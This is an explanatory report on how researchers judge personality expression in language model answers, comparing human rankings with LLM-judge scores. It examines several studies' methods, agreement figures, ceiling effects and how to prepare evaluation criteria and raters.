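# Human Ranking and LLM Judges for Evaluating Personality Expression in Language Model Responses

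## What personality expression is and the two ways of judging it

Personality expression is how strongly a reader perceives a particular trait, such as sociability or anxiety, in a piece of writing. This report covers writing by large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate answers to what users type. Developers want some of these programs to write in character. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists role-playing, games and therapy among the uses. Several techniques can make a model answer as, say, an extravert would, and someone has to judge which works best.

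Researchers usually judge personality expression in one of two ways. They ask people to rank the answers that competing techniques produced, or they prompt another language model, the LLM judge, to assess the answers against written criteria. Some studies do both and compare the results.

### The Big Five and their poles

Most of this work takes its idea of personality from the Big Five, a psychological model with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model came from studying dictionary words that describe people. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a psychology textbook module, describes how Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched a dictionary for such words in 1936 and began with almost 18,000. Many of the words overlap. Sociable people, for example, tend to be friendly and gregarious as well, so one trait can stand for all three words.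 Statistical analysis eventually reduced the list to five such traits.

Each trait has two ends, or poles (some papers call them "aspects"). The table pairs the adjectives that Deng and colleagues used for the ten poles with examples of behaviour from the Noba module.

| Trait | High pole | Low pole | A high scorer, for example | A low scorer, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | open | closed | is curious, imaginative, untraditional | is down-to-earth, with narrow interests |
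| Conscientiousness | conscientious | unconscientious | is organised and never late | is careless and acts on the spur of the moment |
| Extraversion | extraverted | introverted | is the life of the party | prefers a quiet evening reading |
| Agreeableness | agreeable | disagreeable | is forgiving and helpful | is irritable and quick to assert their own rights |
| Neuroticism | neurotic | calm | worries constantly about little things | shrugs off small annoyances |

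Papers often label the high pole of a trait "positive" and the low pole "negative", without implying that the high pole is better. The positive pole of neuroticism, for example, is the anxious one.

Personality traits are continuous scales, and most people score somewhere in the middle, whereas a typical experiment pushes a model towards one extreme and measures how far it moved. The traits are also mostly independent of one another. An answer can be both highly extraverted and highly anxious, so an evaluator needs to know which trait to judge and try to ignore the others.

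### Questions that draw a trait out

A question can reveal a personality trait only if it leaves room for people with different personalities to answer differently. According to Deng and colleagues, people with opposite personalities often give similar answers to "What do you usually do at the weekend?" Their question set, PersonalityBench, uses situational questions, which are short scenarios that present the respondent with a dilemma, competing priorities or a hard choice. They started from concrete behaviours, such as liking to visit new places, and had ChatGPT write scenarios around them that ask only what the respondent would feel or do. For testing, they built about 90 questions per trait in a similar way from an existing collection of everyday social situations.

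The scenario must not supply the answer. In their instructions for question checkers, Deng and colleagues mark one question as biased because it tells respondents they "opened up quickly" to a friend, which is already what an extravert would do. Contreras (2026) followed the same rule in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using prompts that "invite but do not require" the behaviour in question.

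Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, print a case that shows what an evaluator faces. The question asks the model to imagine a party or networking event where it has drawn a group into lively conversation: how does it feel, and what does it do next? The target is the extraverted pole. One technique, a plain instruction in the prompt, produced an answer that begins "I'm totally buzzing with excitement right now!" and goes on to look for new people to bring into the circle. The answer from a rival technique, NPTI, has strangers hugging and high-fiving, then slides into capitals: "EVERYBODY'S IN ON THE ACTION!" Anyone would call both answers extraverted. The evaluator has to say how extraverted each one is, or which is more so. (By the standard of Deng and colleagues the question has a flaw of its own. It announces that the conversation went well, which leaves an introvert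 less to work with.)

### The techniques under comparison

Researchers call a technique for giving a model a personality an induction method. Seven recur in this literature.

- *Simple prompt*: the researcher puts one adjective in the prompt, as in "you are an extraverted person".
- *P²*: the prompt contains a longer description of the trait, which ChatGPT wrote.
- *PAS*: a small classifier, trained with a personality questionnaire, locates the attention heads (parts of the network that relate words to one another) most closely tied to a trait, and the method adjusts them while the model answers.
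- *Activation addition (ActAdd)*: the method compares the model's internal state under two opposing prompts and adds the difference to one layer of the network as the model writes.
- *NPTI*: the method finds neurons that are active more often under one pole than under the other, by a margin of over ten percentage points, then strengthens those of the wanted pole and switches off those of its opposite.
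- *IRIS*: the method changes neurons in much the same way, but keeps a separate set for each of 30 topics and gives most weight to the topics that resemble the question at hand.
- *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)*: further training on example answers changes the model's own parameters. Both Deng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit for the cheaper methods.

The reader sees only the answer, not the method that produced it, and the answer may give an impression that the method's designers did not intend.

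### Self-report, perceived expression and persona quality

Discussions of "LLM personality" tend to conflate a model's description of itself, the impression its answers make, and the value of the resulting persona.

In self-report, a model rates how well each statement in a questionnaire, like those psychologists give to people, describes it, and the ratings add up to a profile. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a review by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), treats this self-assessment as a separate research problem from the personality that models exhibit in their writing. Its third category, recognition, is close to what an LLM judge does. Questionnaires are quick and easy to repeat, but they are a poor substitute for reading what a model writes. Contreras found that self-report barely tracks human ratings of the same models' behaviour, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025)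 reports a similar gap between self-described traits and behaviour.

Human ranking and LLM judging are both meant to measure perceived expression. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) treats its judge's scores as estimates of the traits that come across in the text and does not claim to measure the model's "true" personality.

The personality that comes across in a response can also differ from the one the prompt asked for. Nagao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 hold conversations under different combinations of assigned trait, role and style, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each of the Big Five from 1 to 5. When the prompt named no trait, the model still came across as more conscientious as a shop assistant than in casual chat, and an instruction to write emotionally raised its agreeableness score. For openness, when there was no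 style instruction, the role explained more of the variation in scores than the instruction to be open did (an effect size, ω², of 0.42 against 0.25). A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that an induction method works, since the role or scenario may account for some of it. This is a good reason to compare methods on identical questions.

Persona quality covers more than the strength of one trait. A good persona is recognisable, reads naturally, suits the situation, stays consistent across answers and leaves the model useful. The party answers show that a response can have some of these qualities and lack others. The NPTI answer includes the line "AND WE'RE GETTING THOSE PROSPECTIVES SHOWN!", which is energetic but meaningless. An evaluator whose instructions mention only extraversion could reasonably rank that answer first, while someone who had to talk to the model every day might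 well prefer the other one.

Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that people's behaviour is much less consistent across situations than talk of traits implies. For example, a child who cheats on a school test may follow every rule in a game. If Mischel is right, a persona that displays its trait strongly in every answer will score highly for expression but will not closely resemble a real person. Wei and colleagues built IRIS on this view, so that the same trait could appear differently in a conversation about money than in one about music.

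### Scores, pairs and rankings

Evaluators, human or machine, can give their verdict in three formats.

In *single scoring*, the evaluator reads one response and gives it a number. The judge prompt from Deng and colleagues is typical. It contains a question, one answer, the name of the trait, a list of factors to consider, and instructions to write an explanation of no more than 30 words followed by a rating from 1 to 5. Scores show how strongly the trait is expressed, so an average of 4.8 means something different from an average of 2.9 even without another method for comparison. But once most answers earn a 5, the scores no longer separate good methods from very good ones, and Wei and colleagues report that several methods on PersonalityBench already come close to the maximum.

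In *pairwise comparison*, the evaluator reads two responses to the same question and picks the one that shows the trait more strongly, or declares a tie. This can separate two answers that would both be rated 5, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide what a 5 is. But it takes more work, because k responses to a question form k(k−1)/2 pairs. Four responses require six comparisons, and five require ten. The comparisons can also contradict each other, as when an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

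In a *full ranking*, the evaluator orders all the responses to a question at once. Suppose a reader ranks four answers B, A, D, C, from most to least extraverted. That list implies six verdicts: B over A, B over D, B over C, A over D, A over C, and D over C. The verdicts cannot form a cycle, such as B over A, A over D, and D over B. But the ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so it looks the same whether B is slightly or much more extraverted than A. Ranking is also tiring. The prompts that Deng and colleagues used allow answers of up to 300 words, so a reader ranking four may have to compare up to 1,200 words at once. Wei and colleagues paid their evaluators $0.50 for each set of four responses and $0.30 for rating a single test question, citing the heavier mental load of ranking.

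The terms "pairwise ranking" and "pairwise agreement" can mislead in published papers, because people often ranked more than two answers at once. In the study by Deng and colleagues, five people each ranked five answers to a question, and the researchers later split each ranking into ten pairs to see how often two people agreed. In the study by Wei and colleagues, evaluators ranked four answers shown together on one screen. The LLM judge in both studies scored answers one at a time.

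The people and the judge did different tasks. The people ranked several answers from most to least extraverted, while the judge scored each answer on its own. If the judge gives two answers a 5 and a person ranks one first and the other third, they may not actually disagree, because the person had to put the answers in order and the judge did not. A reader who wants to know whether people and a judge agree would first need to check whether they did the same task.

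### Why researchers use both

Human judgment is the primary standard in principle, because personality expression is by definition something a reader perceives, and the readers of a chatbot's answers are human. But human ranking is slow and costs money. The main automatic comparison by Wei and colleagues covers six methods on two sets of about 450 questions each. That is about 5,400 answers even if each method answered every question only once, and the researchers also repeated much of the comparison on other models. Five graduate students could not rank that many answers in a few days.

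The study by Contreras divides the rating between LLM judges and people in the usual way. Each of 25 models answered 20 prompts five times, which produced 2,500 answers. Three LLM judges together rated all of them, though none rated models from its own developer. To check the judges, 151 people recruited online supplied 906 ratings of a subset of 300 answers.

LLM judges need to be checked against an outside standard. Contreras asked human raters and LLM judges how wordy each model was, meaning how much it offered beyond what the user had requested. The LLM judges' ratings closely followed the word count (a correlation of .87), while the human ratings followed it only loosely (.44). The LLM judges seem to have largely equated length with wordiness, while people distinguished more between the two. Adding another LLM judge might not expose this kind of error, since two language models can share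 the same bias. Nagao and colleagues had a second model rescore their English conversations and found moderate to strong agreement between the two models, but they declined to treat this as evidence that human readers would have given the same scores.

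## Two studies that used both methods

Deng and colleagues in 2024 and Wei and colleagues in April 2026 both had people rank answers and an LLM judge score them. Both studies used the PersonalityBench benchmark and ran their main experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Three methods (the simple prompt, P² and NPTI) appear in both human rankings. Readers can therefore compare the people's rankings with the judge's scores, and one group's rankings with the other's.

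### How the judge's scores work

Deng and colleagues used ChatGPT as their judge. Their prompt specifies a fixed format for the rating so that a program can extract the number. It has blanks for the trait and the factors to consider, but the researchers did not publish the factors. These were probably similar to the six keywords per trait in their guidelines for people who checked trait descriptions. The keywords for extraversion include friendliness, assertiveness and cheerfulness.

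The judge also rates fluency from 1 to 5, using a separate prompt. This prompt includes the answer but not the question, with an instruction to ignore length and informal language. An answer could therefore get full marks for fluency even if it has little to do with the question.

Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as their judge. They set it to always choose the most probable next word, which makes its ratings nearly the same each time it rates the same response.

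Each published trait score combines the two poles. The judge rates how strongly the high pole shows in every answer, including answers that are meant to show the low pole. A successful introverted answer should get a low rating for extraversion, so the researchers subtract the ratings of low-pole answers from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5. They then add the two averages:

score = (mean rating of high-pole answers) + (6 − mean rating of low-pole answers)

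Suppose a method's extraverted answers average 4.9 for extraversion and its introverted answers average 1.2. The score is 4.9 + 4.8 = 9.7, out of a maximum of 10.

The scale effectively starts at 6, which is the score of a method that has no effect. With such a method, the model writes the same kind of answer whichever pole the researcher asks for. If those answers average 3.5, the score is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, and it would still be 6 if they averaged 2 or 4, because the score is 6 plus the gap between the two poles' averages. A method scores below 6 only if it pushes the model the wrong way.

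This makes some of the scores much worse than they look. PAS, the method that adjusts attention heads, averages 6.93, which means the two poles were less than one point apart out of a possible four. The simple prompt scores 6.31 on openness, so the judge found almost no difference between the answers of an "open" person and a "closed" one. Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in three other models, where the simple prompt's openness score ranged from 6.08 to 6.64.

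Both studies also used the judge's scores to tune a method they were testing. NPTI has a setting for how strongly it adjusts the model's neurons. Deng and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest trait score, as long as fluency stayed about the same as with the prompt-based methods. Wei and colleagues chose the setting for IRIS in the same way. A method tuned to a judge's ratings may do better with that judge than with human readers, so the human rankings are a more important check than their small size suggests.

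### How the people ranked the answers

Deng and colleagues picked 20 questions for each of the ten poles, 200 in all. Five people ranked the answers from NPTI, the simple prompt, P², PAS and fine-tuning by how well they expressed the target trait. The judge also scored activation addition, which the people did not rank. The researchers then averaged each method's ranks. They do not mention shuffling the answers or hiding which method produced each answer.

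Any two evaluators put between 65% and 87% of answer pairs in the same order, and the average was about 75%. (The paper's text gives the lowest figure as 67%, but its table gives 65%.) One evaluator agreed with the other four 81% of the time on average, while the three who agreed least with the others averaged about 72%.

PAS made the average agreement of 75% easier to reach. It came last on four of the five traits, and four of the ten pairs in every ranking include it. In the extreme case where two evaluators always agreed about PAS, they would need to agree on only 58% of the other six pairs to reach 75% overall.

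The five published mean ranks add up to 13.15, but they should add up to 15 if each evaluator gave the five answers separate places from 1 to 5. The most likely explanation is that evaluators could declare ties and that tied answers shared the better place. If so, a typical ranking had ties in nearly two of its ten pairs of answers. Deng and colleagues do not discuss ties or explain how they counted them. If there were ties, the agreement expected from chance would no longer be 50%.

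Wei and colleagues described a more careful procedure. Their five evaluators were graduate students in psychology, who first filled in a Big Five questionnaire and then reviewed the narrower characteristics that make up each trait. The researchers gave the evaluators and the LLM judge the same descriptions of what to look for. In a pilot, the evaluators agreed on 72.5% of pairs on average. The researchers give no agreement figure for the main ranking.

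For the main ranking, Wei and colleagues drew 30 samples for each pole, 300 in all, from the benchmark's test questions. The evaluator chose a trait and a pole on a web page, which then showed a question and four unlabeled answers in random order. The answers came from the simple prompt, P², NPTI and IRIS. In this ranking, the mean ranks add up to exactly 10, as they should when four answers are ranked without ties.

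It is not clear how many rankings the evaluators completed. The researchers report the percentage of first, second, third and fourth places each method received, and those percentages cannot come from exactly 300 rankings. They fit a total of 178 perfectly, but they would also fit a much larger total, such as 1,500 if all five evaluators had ranked every sample. The fewer the rankings, the more chance could have affected the averages, and a later section explains how to calculate this.

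### The overall order of the methods

The table shows the judge's scores beside the ranks from the study by Wei and colleagues. If the evaluators had ordered the answers at random, each method would have had a mean rank of about 2.5.

| Method | Judge's score (maximum 10) | Mean human rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 9.59 | 2.18 | 35.4% | 15.2% |
| P² | 9.43 | 2.42 | 29.2% | 23.0% |
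| NPTI | 9.43 | 2.62 | 19.1% | 29.2% |
| Simple prompt | 8.39 | 2.78 | 16.3% | 32.6% |

The judge and the human evaluators ranked the methods in the same order, except that the judge tied P² and NPTI. This is decent evidence that the judge can tell better methods from worse ones, though with only four methods, a random ordering would put IRIS first and the simple prompt last one time in twelve. The human preferences were also fairly mild. IRIS won, but evaluators ranked another answer first nearly two-thirds of the time.

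The sizes of the gaps match much less closely. The judge scored NPTI 1.04 points above the simple prompt, but IRIS only 0.16 points above P². In the human rankings, NPTI led the simple prompt by 0.16 of a place, which was less than IRIS's lead of 0.24 over P². The judge's scores alone would suggest that NPTI was far better than the simple prompt and that IRIS was barely better than P², but the human ranks do not support that conclusion.

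A breakdown by trait explains part of the mismatch. Neuroticism and openness account for about 94% of the simple prompt's deficit against NPTI, and the judge scored the two methods almost level on the other three traits. Failing badly on two of five traits lowers a method's average score a lot, but it affects the mean rank less because an answer can't rank below last, however poor it is. The mismatch doesn't make either measure wrong, since the judge's average measures how far apart the poles are, while the mean rank reflects how often readers found a rival's answer more expressive.

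IRIS's lead over NPTI also depends on one trait. It scored 1.13 points higher on openness but slightly lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and without openness its average would have been below NPTI's. Wei and colleagues do not split the human ranks by trait, so readers cannot tell whether the human evaluators saw the same pattern.

### Trait by trait

Deng and colleagues do give human ranks for each trait, which allows a closer comparison. In the table below, each cell lists the five methods from best to worst, with the judge's scores in one column and the mean human ranks in the next. The last column gives the number of pairs of methods that the judge and the people put in the same order, excluding pairs to which the judge gave equal scores.

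| Trait | Order by judge's score | Order by human rank | Pairs in the same order (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | NPTI 9.92; P² 9.54; fine-tuning 9.42; simple prompt 7.18; PAS 6.98 | NPTI 1.85; P² 2.28; fine-tuning 2.60; simple prompt 3.15; PAS 3.69 | 10 of 10 |
| Openness | fine-tuning 9.66; P² 9.21; NPTI 8.50; PAS 6.93; simple prompt 6.31 | fine-tuning 2.12; P² 2.13; NPTI 2.48; PAS 3.00; simple prompt 3.25 | 10 of 10 |
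| Extraversion | NPTI and fine-tuning 9.86; simple prompt 9.50; P² 9.46; PAS 7.57 | NPTI 2.09; fine-tuning 2.21; P² 2.39; simple prompt 2.58; PAS 3.80 | 8 of 9 |
| Conscientiousness | NPTI 9.25; simple prompt and P² 9.24; fine-tuning 9.23; PAS 6.69 | P² 2.41; fine-tuning 2.49; NPTI 2.51; simple prompt 2.63; PAS 3.31 | 6 of 9 |
| Agreeableness | fine-tuning 9.87; simple prompt 9.72; P² 9.68; NPTI 9.64; PAS 6.48 | simple prompt 2.33; NPTI 2.40; P² 2.41; fine-tuning 2.45; PAS 3.21 | 6 of 10 |

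The judge and the people produced identical orders on neuroticism and openness. The agreement on openness is more impressive because both ranked the simple prompt below PAS, which came last on every other trait. That agreement can't just reflect a general impression that PAS is poor.

On agreeableness, the judge scored fine-tuning highest, but people ranked it fourth. This disagreement is minor because the top four methods were close on both measures, with human ranks between 2.33 and 2.45 and judge scores between 9.64 and 9.87. On conscientiousness, the judge's scores for four methods were also close, within 0.02 points of one another. People separated those methods somewhat more and preferred P².

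Altogether, the judge and the people agree on 40 of 48 pairs, or 83%. As with the agreement between evaluators, PAS inflates this figure, because the judge and the people agree on all 20 pairs that include it. Without PAS, they agree on 20 of 28 pairs, or 71%.

In all eight mismatches, the judge's two scores differ by less than a quarter of a point. Of the 14 pairs with gaps that small, the people agreed with the judge on six, slightly fewer than the seven expected by chance. They agreed with the judge on all 34 pairs with larger gaps. This pattern comes from one study with five methods and five evaluators, and the 48 pairs are not independent, since each method appears in several of them. It still suggests considering the size of the gap when reading such tables, because the judge's scores predicted the human order only when the gap was larger.

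The ranks also raise doubts about treating fine-tuning as the upper limit for methods that need less compute. Fine-tuning has the highest average judge score, 9.61, but people in the 2024 study ranked it third overall, with a mean rank of 2.37 against 2.27 for NPTI and 2.32 for P². The differences are small, but they give no sign that readers found fine-tuned answers more expressive. Wei and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their human ranking, so their conclusion that IRIS comes close to the upper limit rests on the judge's scores alone.

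### Scores near the ceiling

Small gaps are common in these tables because most of the scores are close to 10. On extraversion, four of the five methods that people ranked score at least 9.46. The scores are even closer together in some of the later experiments. Wei and colleagues also ran IRIS on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, including one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. On neuroticism, IRIS scored 10.00 with zero variance on all three, so every answer got the highest possible rating. Readers would probably notice some difference between the answers of the 0.6-billion and 14-billion models, though perhaps not in how anxious they sound.

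The fluency scores leave even less room to distinguish the methods. In the study by Deng and colleagues, both prompt-based methods got 10.0 on extraversion and neuroticism, again with no variance. NPTI scored 9.88 on extraversion, a high mark for a method that can produce answers like the party monologue in capitals quoted earlier.

A ceiling also makes the variance harder to interpret. Both papers treat low variance as a sign that a method expresses personality consistently. But ratings that are nearly all 5 cannot vary much, even if the answers do. From a variance of 0.06, we can tell that almost every answer met the judge's standard for a 5, but we learn little about how much the answers differ beyond that standard.

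Wei and colleagues built a second, harder set of questions, SPBench, which covers 30 topics evenly. Scores fell from 9.59 to 9.26 for IRIS and from 9.61 to 9.27 for fine-tuning. But the gap between the best and worst of the top four methods (fine-tuning, IRIS, P² and NPTI) was 0.18 points on both benchmarks, so the harder questions did not make these methods easier to tell apart. The researchers did not collect human rankings on SPBench, so nobody knows whether readers would have separated them.

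The judge may give so many top marks because the answers deserve them. *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on another way of steering a model's internal activations, provides some support for this. Three human experts and two LLM judges rated 200 answers on the same scale from 1 to 5, without seeing one another's scores or how strongly the researchers had steered the model. The judges' scores correlated closely with the experts' (above 0.87), and the paper concludes that scores cluster at the top because of the answers themselves.

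That is good evidence that people, too, consider the strongest answers worth a 5. It doesn't show that those answers are equally strong, because the experts, like the judges, couldn't score anything above 5. The graduate students who ranked answers for Wei and colleagues had no such limit, and they put IRIS first more than twice as often as last. The judge might have separated the methods better if it had compared answers as the students did, but neither study tried this.

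### Two panels, two orders

The judge gave NPTI and P² the same score, 9.43, but the two groups of people disagreed about which was better. In 2024, people ranked NPTI slightly ahead, with a mean rank of 2.27 against 2.32 for P². In 2026, they ranked P² ahead, with a mean rank of 2.42 against 2.62 for NPTI.

Wei and colleagues seem to have reused the judge scores published by Deng and colleagues. Their scores for the simple prompt, P², activation addition, NPTI and fine-tuning match the earlier ones to the second decimal place on every trait, and so do the variances. A fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce all 50 figures. Reusing published results is common, but it means that the two studies provide two sets of human ranks and only one set of judge scores for these methods, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the judge's tie.

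The reversal rests partly on a 2024 gap of only 0.05 of a place, which another 200 questions might have closed or reversed. The 2026 gap is four times as large. Together, the results are equally consistent with a modest preference for P² and with two methods so close that their order depends on who is reading.

The tie also conceals differences between traits that cancel out. In the 2024 ranking, people preferred NPTI on neuroticism and extraversion, by 0.43 and 0.30 of a place, and P² on openness and conscientiousness, by 0.35 and 0.10. The judge's scores broadly match these preferences, favouring NPTI on neuroticism and extraversion and P² on openness. Which method wins overall therefore depends on how much each trait counts. If the 2026 panel really completed only 178 rankings, and these included more questions about openness than about neuroticism, that alone could have put P² ahead.

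NPTI's mean rank also depends on which methods it was ranked against, because a method's mean rank is one plus the average number of rivals that readers place above it. The evaluators in 2024 compared NPTI with PAS and fine-tuning. In 2026, those two were replaced by IRIS, which works in much the same way as NPTI and may do well on the same questions. Suppose readers usually found IRIS slightly better than NPTI but were more divided between IRIS and P². NPTI would then have a worse mean rank than P² even if readers were evenly split between NPTI and P². A count of how often readers placed NPTI above P² would show which of the two they preferred, but neither paper provides one.

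The evaluators differed too. Wei and colleagues used psychology students and first trained them in the traits. Deng and colleagues describe their rankers only as five human judges. They say more about the five Chinese undergraduates with certified English who checked the benchmark's questions, and these may have been the same people. Readers trained to look for the components of a trait might give more credit to an answer that covers several of them, and P² puts a full description of the trait in the prompt. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by giving the same answers to trained and untrained readers.

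Two panels of five people ranked P² and NPTI in different orders, so no single ranking from an LLM judge could have matched both. A judge that disagrees with one panel about two closely matched methods is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Agreement about methods and about answers

Wei and colleagues describe their human results as consistent with the judge's, which is true of the overall order of the methods. Neither they nor Deng and colleagues report how often the judge and the people agreed about individual answers, where agreement could be much lower than on the overall order.

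Suppose, for example, that people and the judge each prefer method A to method B on 55 questions out of 100. Both will conclude that A is better. But if their preferences on particular questions are unrelated, they will pick the same answer only about half the time (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505). Averages over many questions can therefore agree even when the individual verdicts often don't. Agreement between averages may be enough for choosing between methods, but it would not be enough for using the judge to find the weak answers in a set or to pick the better of two answers before a user sees them.

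The researchers could have checked this by taking each pair of answers in a human ranking and looking up which one the judge had rated higher. But for the best methods, most pairs would have been ties. On neuroticism, IRIS scored 9.94 and NPTI scored 9.92. If the judge gave whole-number ratings, at most about 3% of IRIS's answers and 4% of NPTI's got less than the top rating, so the judge would have rated both answers equally in at least 93% of comparisons between the two.

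## Preparing the criteria, the raters and the judge

The many tied scores in these two studies stem from how the researchers described each trait and from their choice to ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 5. They made both decisions before anyone read an answer. Researchers planning a similar study face the same decisions, starting with the criteria.

### From a trait to signs on the page

A trait name alone is too vague to judge by, so evaluators need to know what the trait looks like in a few hundred words of text. Low conscientiousness, for example, is easy to miss. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, had pairs of models debate public questions in turns of under 50 words, and told each model to be high or low in every Big Five trait. Other models then read the whole conversation and guessed the levels. In debates between GPT-4o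 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o as judge recognised about 97% of the speakers told to be highly conscientious, but only 11% to 13% of those told to be low in conscientiousness. The judge may have missed signs of carelessness, or the speakers may not have shown any, since a debate gives them little opportunity for behaviour such as missing deadlines.

The criteria naturally start with a definition of the trait. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee, 2025) contrasts self-disciplined, organised people with inefficient, careless ones. But the evaluator still has to work out what carelessness looks like in, say, an answer about a family holiday.

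The same study shows this going badly with a different trait, extraversion. The researchers built an introverted and an extraverted version of a chatbot that explains Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach", and wrote 94 questions for them. They gave their judge, Google's Gemini, a one-sentence definition of extraversion and asked it to label each answer "Extrovert" or "Introvert". Gemini labelled most answers from both versions introverted, even though the extraverted one used emojis in every conversation and wrote longer answers on average. Its most common reasons included "detailed explanation" and "prefers written", which would fit almost any written answer from a poetry expert. Gemini had no list of signs to look for, and it seems to have mistaken features of the expert role for signs of introversion.

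The next step is therefore to split the trait into facets, its narrower characteristics. Deng and colleagues list six for conscientiousness: self-efficacy (confidence in getting things done), orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline and cautiousness. Wei and colleagues use short statements, such as "Keep my promises", "Pay my bills on time" and "Avoid mistakes". All of these describe the high pole, so someone has to write descriptions of the low pole. Adding "not" to each statement isn't enough, because an answer that never mentions tidiness doesn't necessarily come from an untidy person.

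The last step is to describe signs that an evaluator could point to in an answer. The table lists such signs for a question in Wei and colleagues' paper, in which friends are coming to stay the night and the respondent has an important work deadline the next day.

| Facet | Sign of low conscientiousness (illustrative) | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | expects to botch the work and shrugs it off | worrying about the work (neuroticism) |
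| Orderliness | has lost the notes and leaves the spare room in a mess | simply not mentioning tidying |
| Dutifulness | plans to hand the work in late without telling anyone | putting friends first (agreeableness) |
| Achievement-striving | aims for whatever will just about pass | modesty about one's ability |
| Self-discipline | starts the work, then watches films all evening | finding the work boring |
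| Cautiousness | invites more people without thinking about the deadline | enjoying something new (openness) |

The third column matters because one action can fit several traits. Deng and colleagues print answers from a persona meant to be both open and unconscientious. An invitation to try a new adventure activity clashes with a family trip, and in NPTI's answer the persona cancels the trip because the family "can always plan another". That could show a weak sense of duty, a taste for adventure, or both. The ambiguity matters little here because the persona was supposed to have both traits, but in a test of conscientiousness alone, the criteria would have to specify whether this answer counts as low conscientiousness.

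They should also specify whether evaluators are to judge the language of an answer or what the speaker does. Asked about the deadline, NPTI's conscientious persona says that work takes priority and promises a "solid block of time" for it. But it schedules that block for the next morning, when the work is due, and leaves preparing the house until afterwards, when the guests will already have spent the night there. An evaluator looking for organised language might give this answer a 5, while one who checked whether the plan made sense would probably give it a lower score.

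Finally, evaluators need a way to say that an answer reveals nothing about the trait. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 meant a balanced display of the trait, and a separate category for texts in which the trait could not be identified. The LLM judge found no signs of the trait in nearly half of the texts that models wrote to show some level of neuroticism. On an ordinary scale from 1 to 5, a judge might well give such a text a 1 for neuroticism, and the researcher would then count it as a successful portrayal of a calm person.

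### Expression, fluency and fit

An answer can express a trait strongly and still be badly written or unsuitable, so these should be separate questions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of five models to push them towards either pole of a trait, and reported trait and fluency scores separately, each from 1 to 5. When they pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards low conscientiousness, its trait score fell from 3.5 to 1.4, as intended, but its fluency also fell, from 4.7 to 3.4. Fluency fell in the other four models too, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

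Poor prose may mean that the steering damaged the text, or that a careless persona is writing carelessly. A judge asked only one overall question could mistake garbled sentences for carelessness, or mark down a convincing careless persona for poor prose. Separate scores for personality and fluency help avoid both errors, and also make it possible to limit the damage from steering. In this study, the researchers looked for the strongest steering that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above, although several reported averages fall below that.

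General ability tests can miss incoherent text, so coherence needs its own rating. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards six personas, such as a humorous one and a sycophantic one, and had a judge rate trait expression and coherency from 0 to 100. As the steering grew stronger, the text eventually became incoherent, yet scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% of their original level for every persona but one.

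Fit to the situation is harder to define, and whoever writes the criteria may have to decide some awkward cases in advance. Wei and colleagues show three replies from a "closed" persona asked to write a fairy tale. Two methods produced grumbling followed by a tale, while IRIS produced a refusal and a complaint about people who expect favours. They consider the refusal more natural for someone low in openness. A user who wanted a fairy tale would probably disagree, and the complaint arguably sounds more disagreeable than closed. Evaluators need to know whether to count a refusal as good expression, poor fit, or both.

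Human raters can first rank the answers for expression, then mark any that are unreadable or miss the point of the question. An LLM judge can assess each criterion in a separate prompt, as one did for fluency in the study by Deng and colleagues.

### Preparing the people

The choice of raters depends on whose impression matters. Psychology students know the facets and may notice when an answer covers only one of them, but they are not typical of the model's users. If the aim is to learn what users perceive, ordinary readers with some training may be better.

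Ordinary readers can also be reliable, at least when they compare texts instead of scoring them. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reused two collections of political texts that trained online workers had compared in pairs and experts had scored one at a time. The workers' and experts' results correlated at 0.77 for one collection and 0.85 for the other, where 1 would mean an identical order. According to the original study of those texts, the workers' comparisons were more reliable than the experts' scores. Nobody seems to have run the same test on personality.

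Raters then need to learn the criteria. Wei and colleagues gave their raters a personality questionnaire, which quickly shows what each trait covers because it lists typical behaviours one by one. It might also encourage raters to judge others against themselves, so that a very tidy rater rates others as careless. The researchers did not test whether the questionnaire helped.

Practice items are more useful when they come with reasons. Deng and colleagues' instructions for people checking their trait descriptions are a good model. One example describes a person who likes routine and finds abstract discussions confusing. Most people would rightly say that it describes low openness, but the correct verdict is "No" because the description had to cover at least five of the trait's six keywords, and it omits artistic interests and emotionality. A trainee who answered "Yes" would learn little from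 the verdict without that explanation.

The same researchers asked people who checked questions to write down how someone at each pole would respond, which makes it harder to click through the items without thinking. Molchanova and colleagues similarly had their eight raters choose reasons for each score from a list and highlight the words that persuaded them. Such records also help when two raters disagree, because they show whether one of them missed something or both saw it and weighed it differently.

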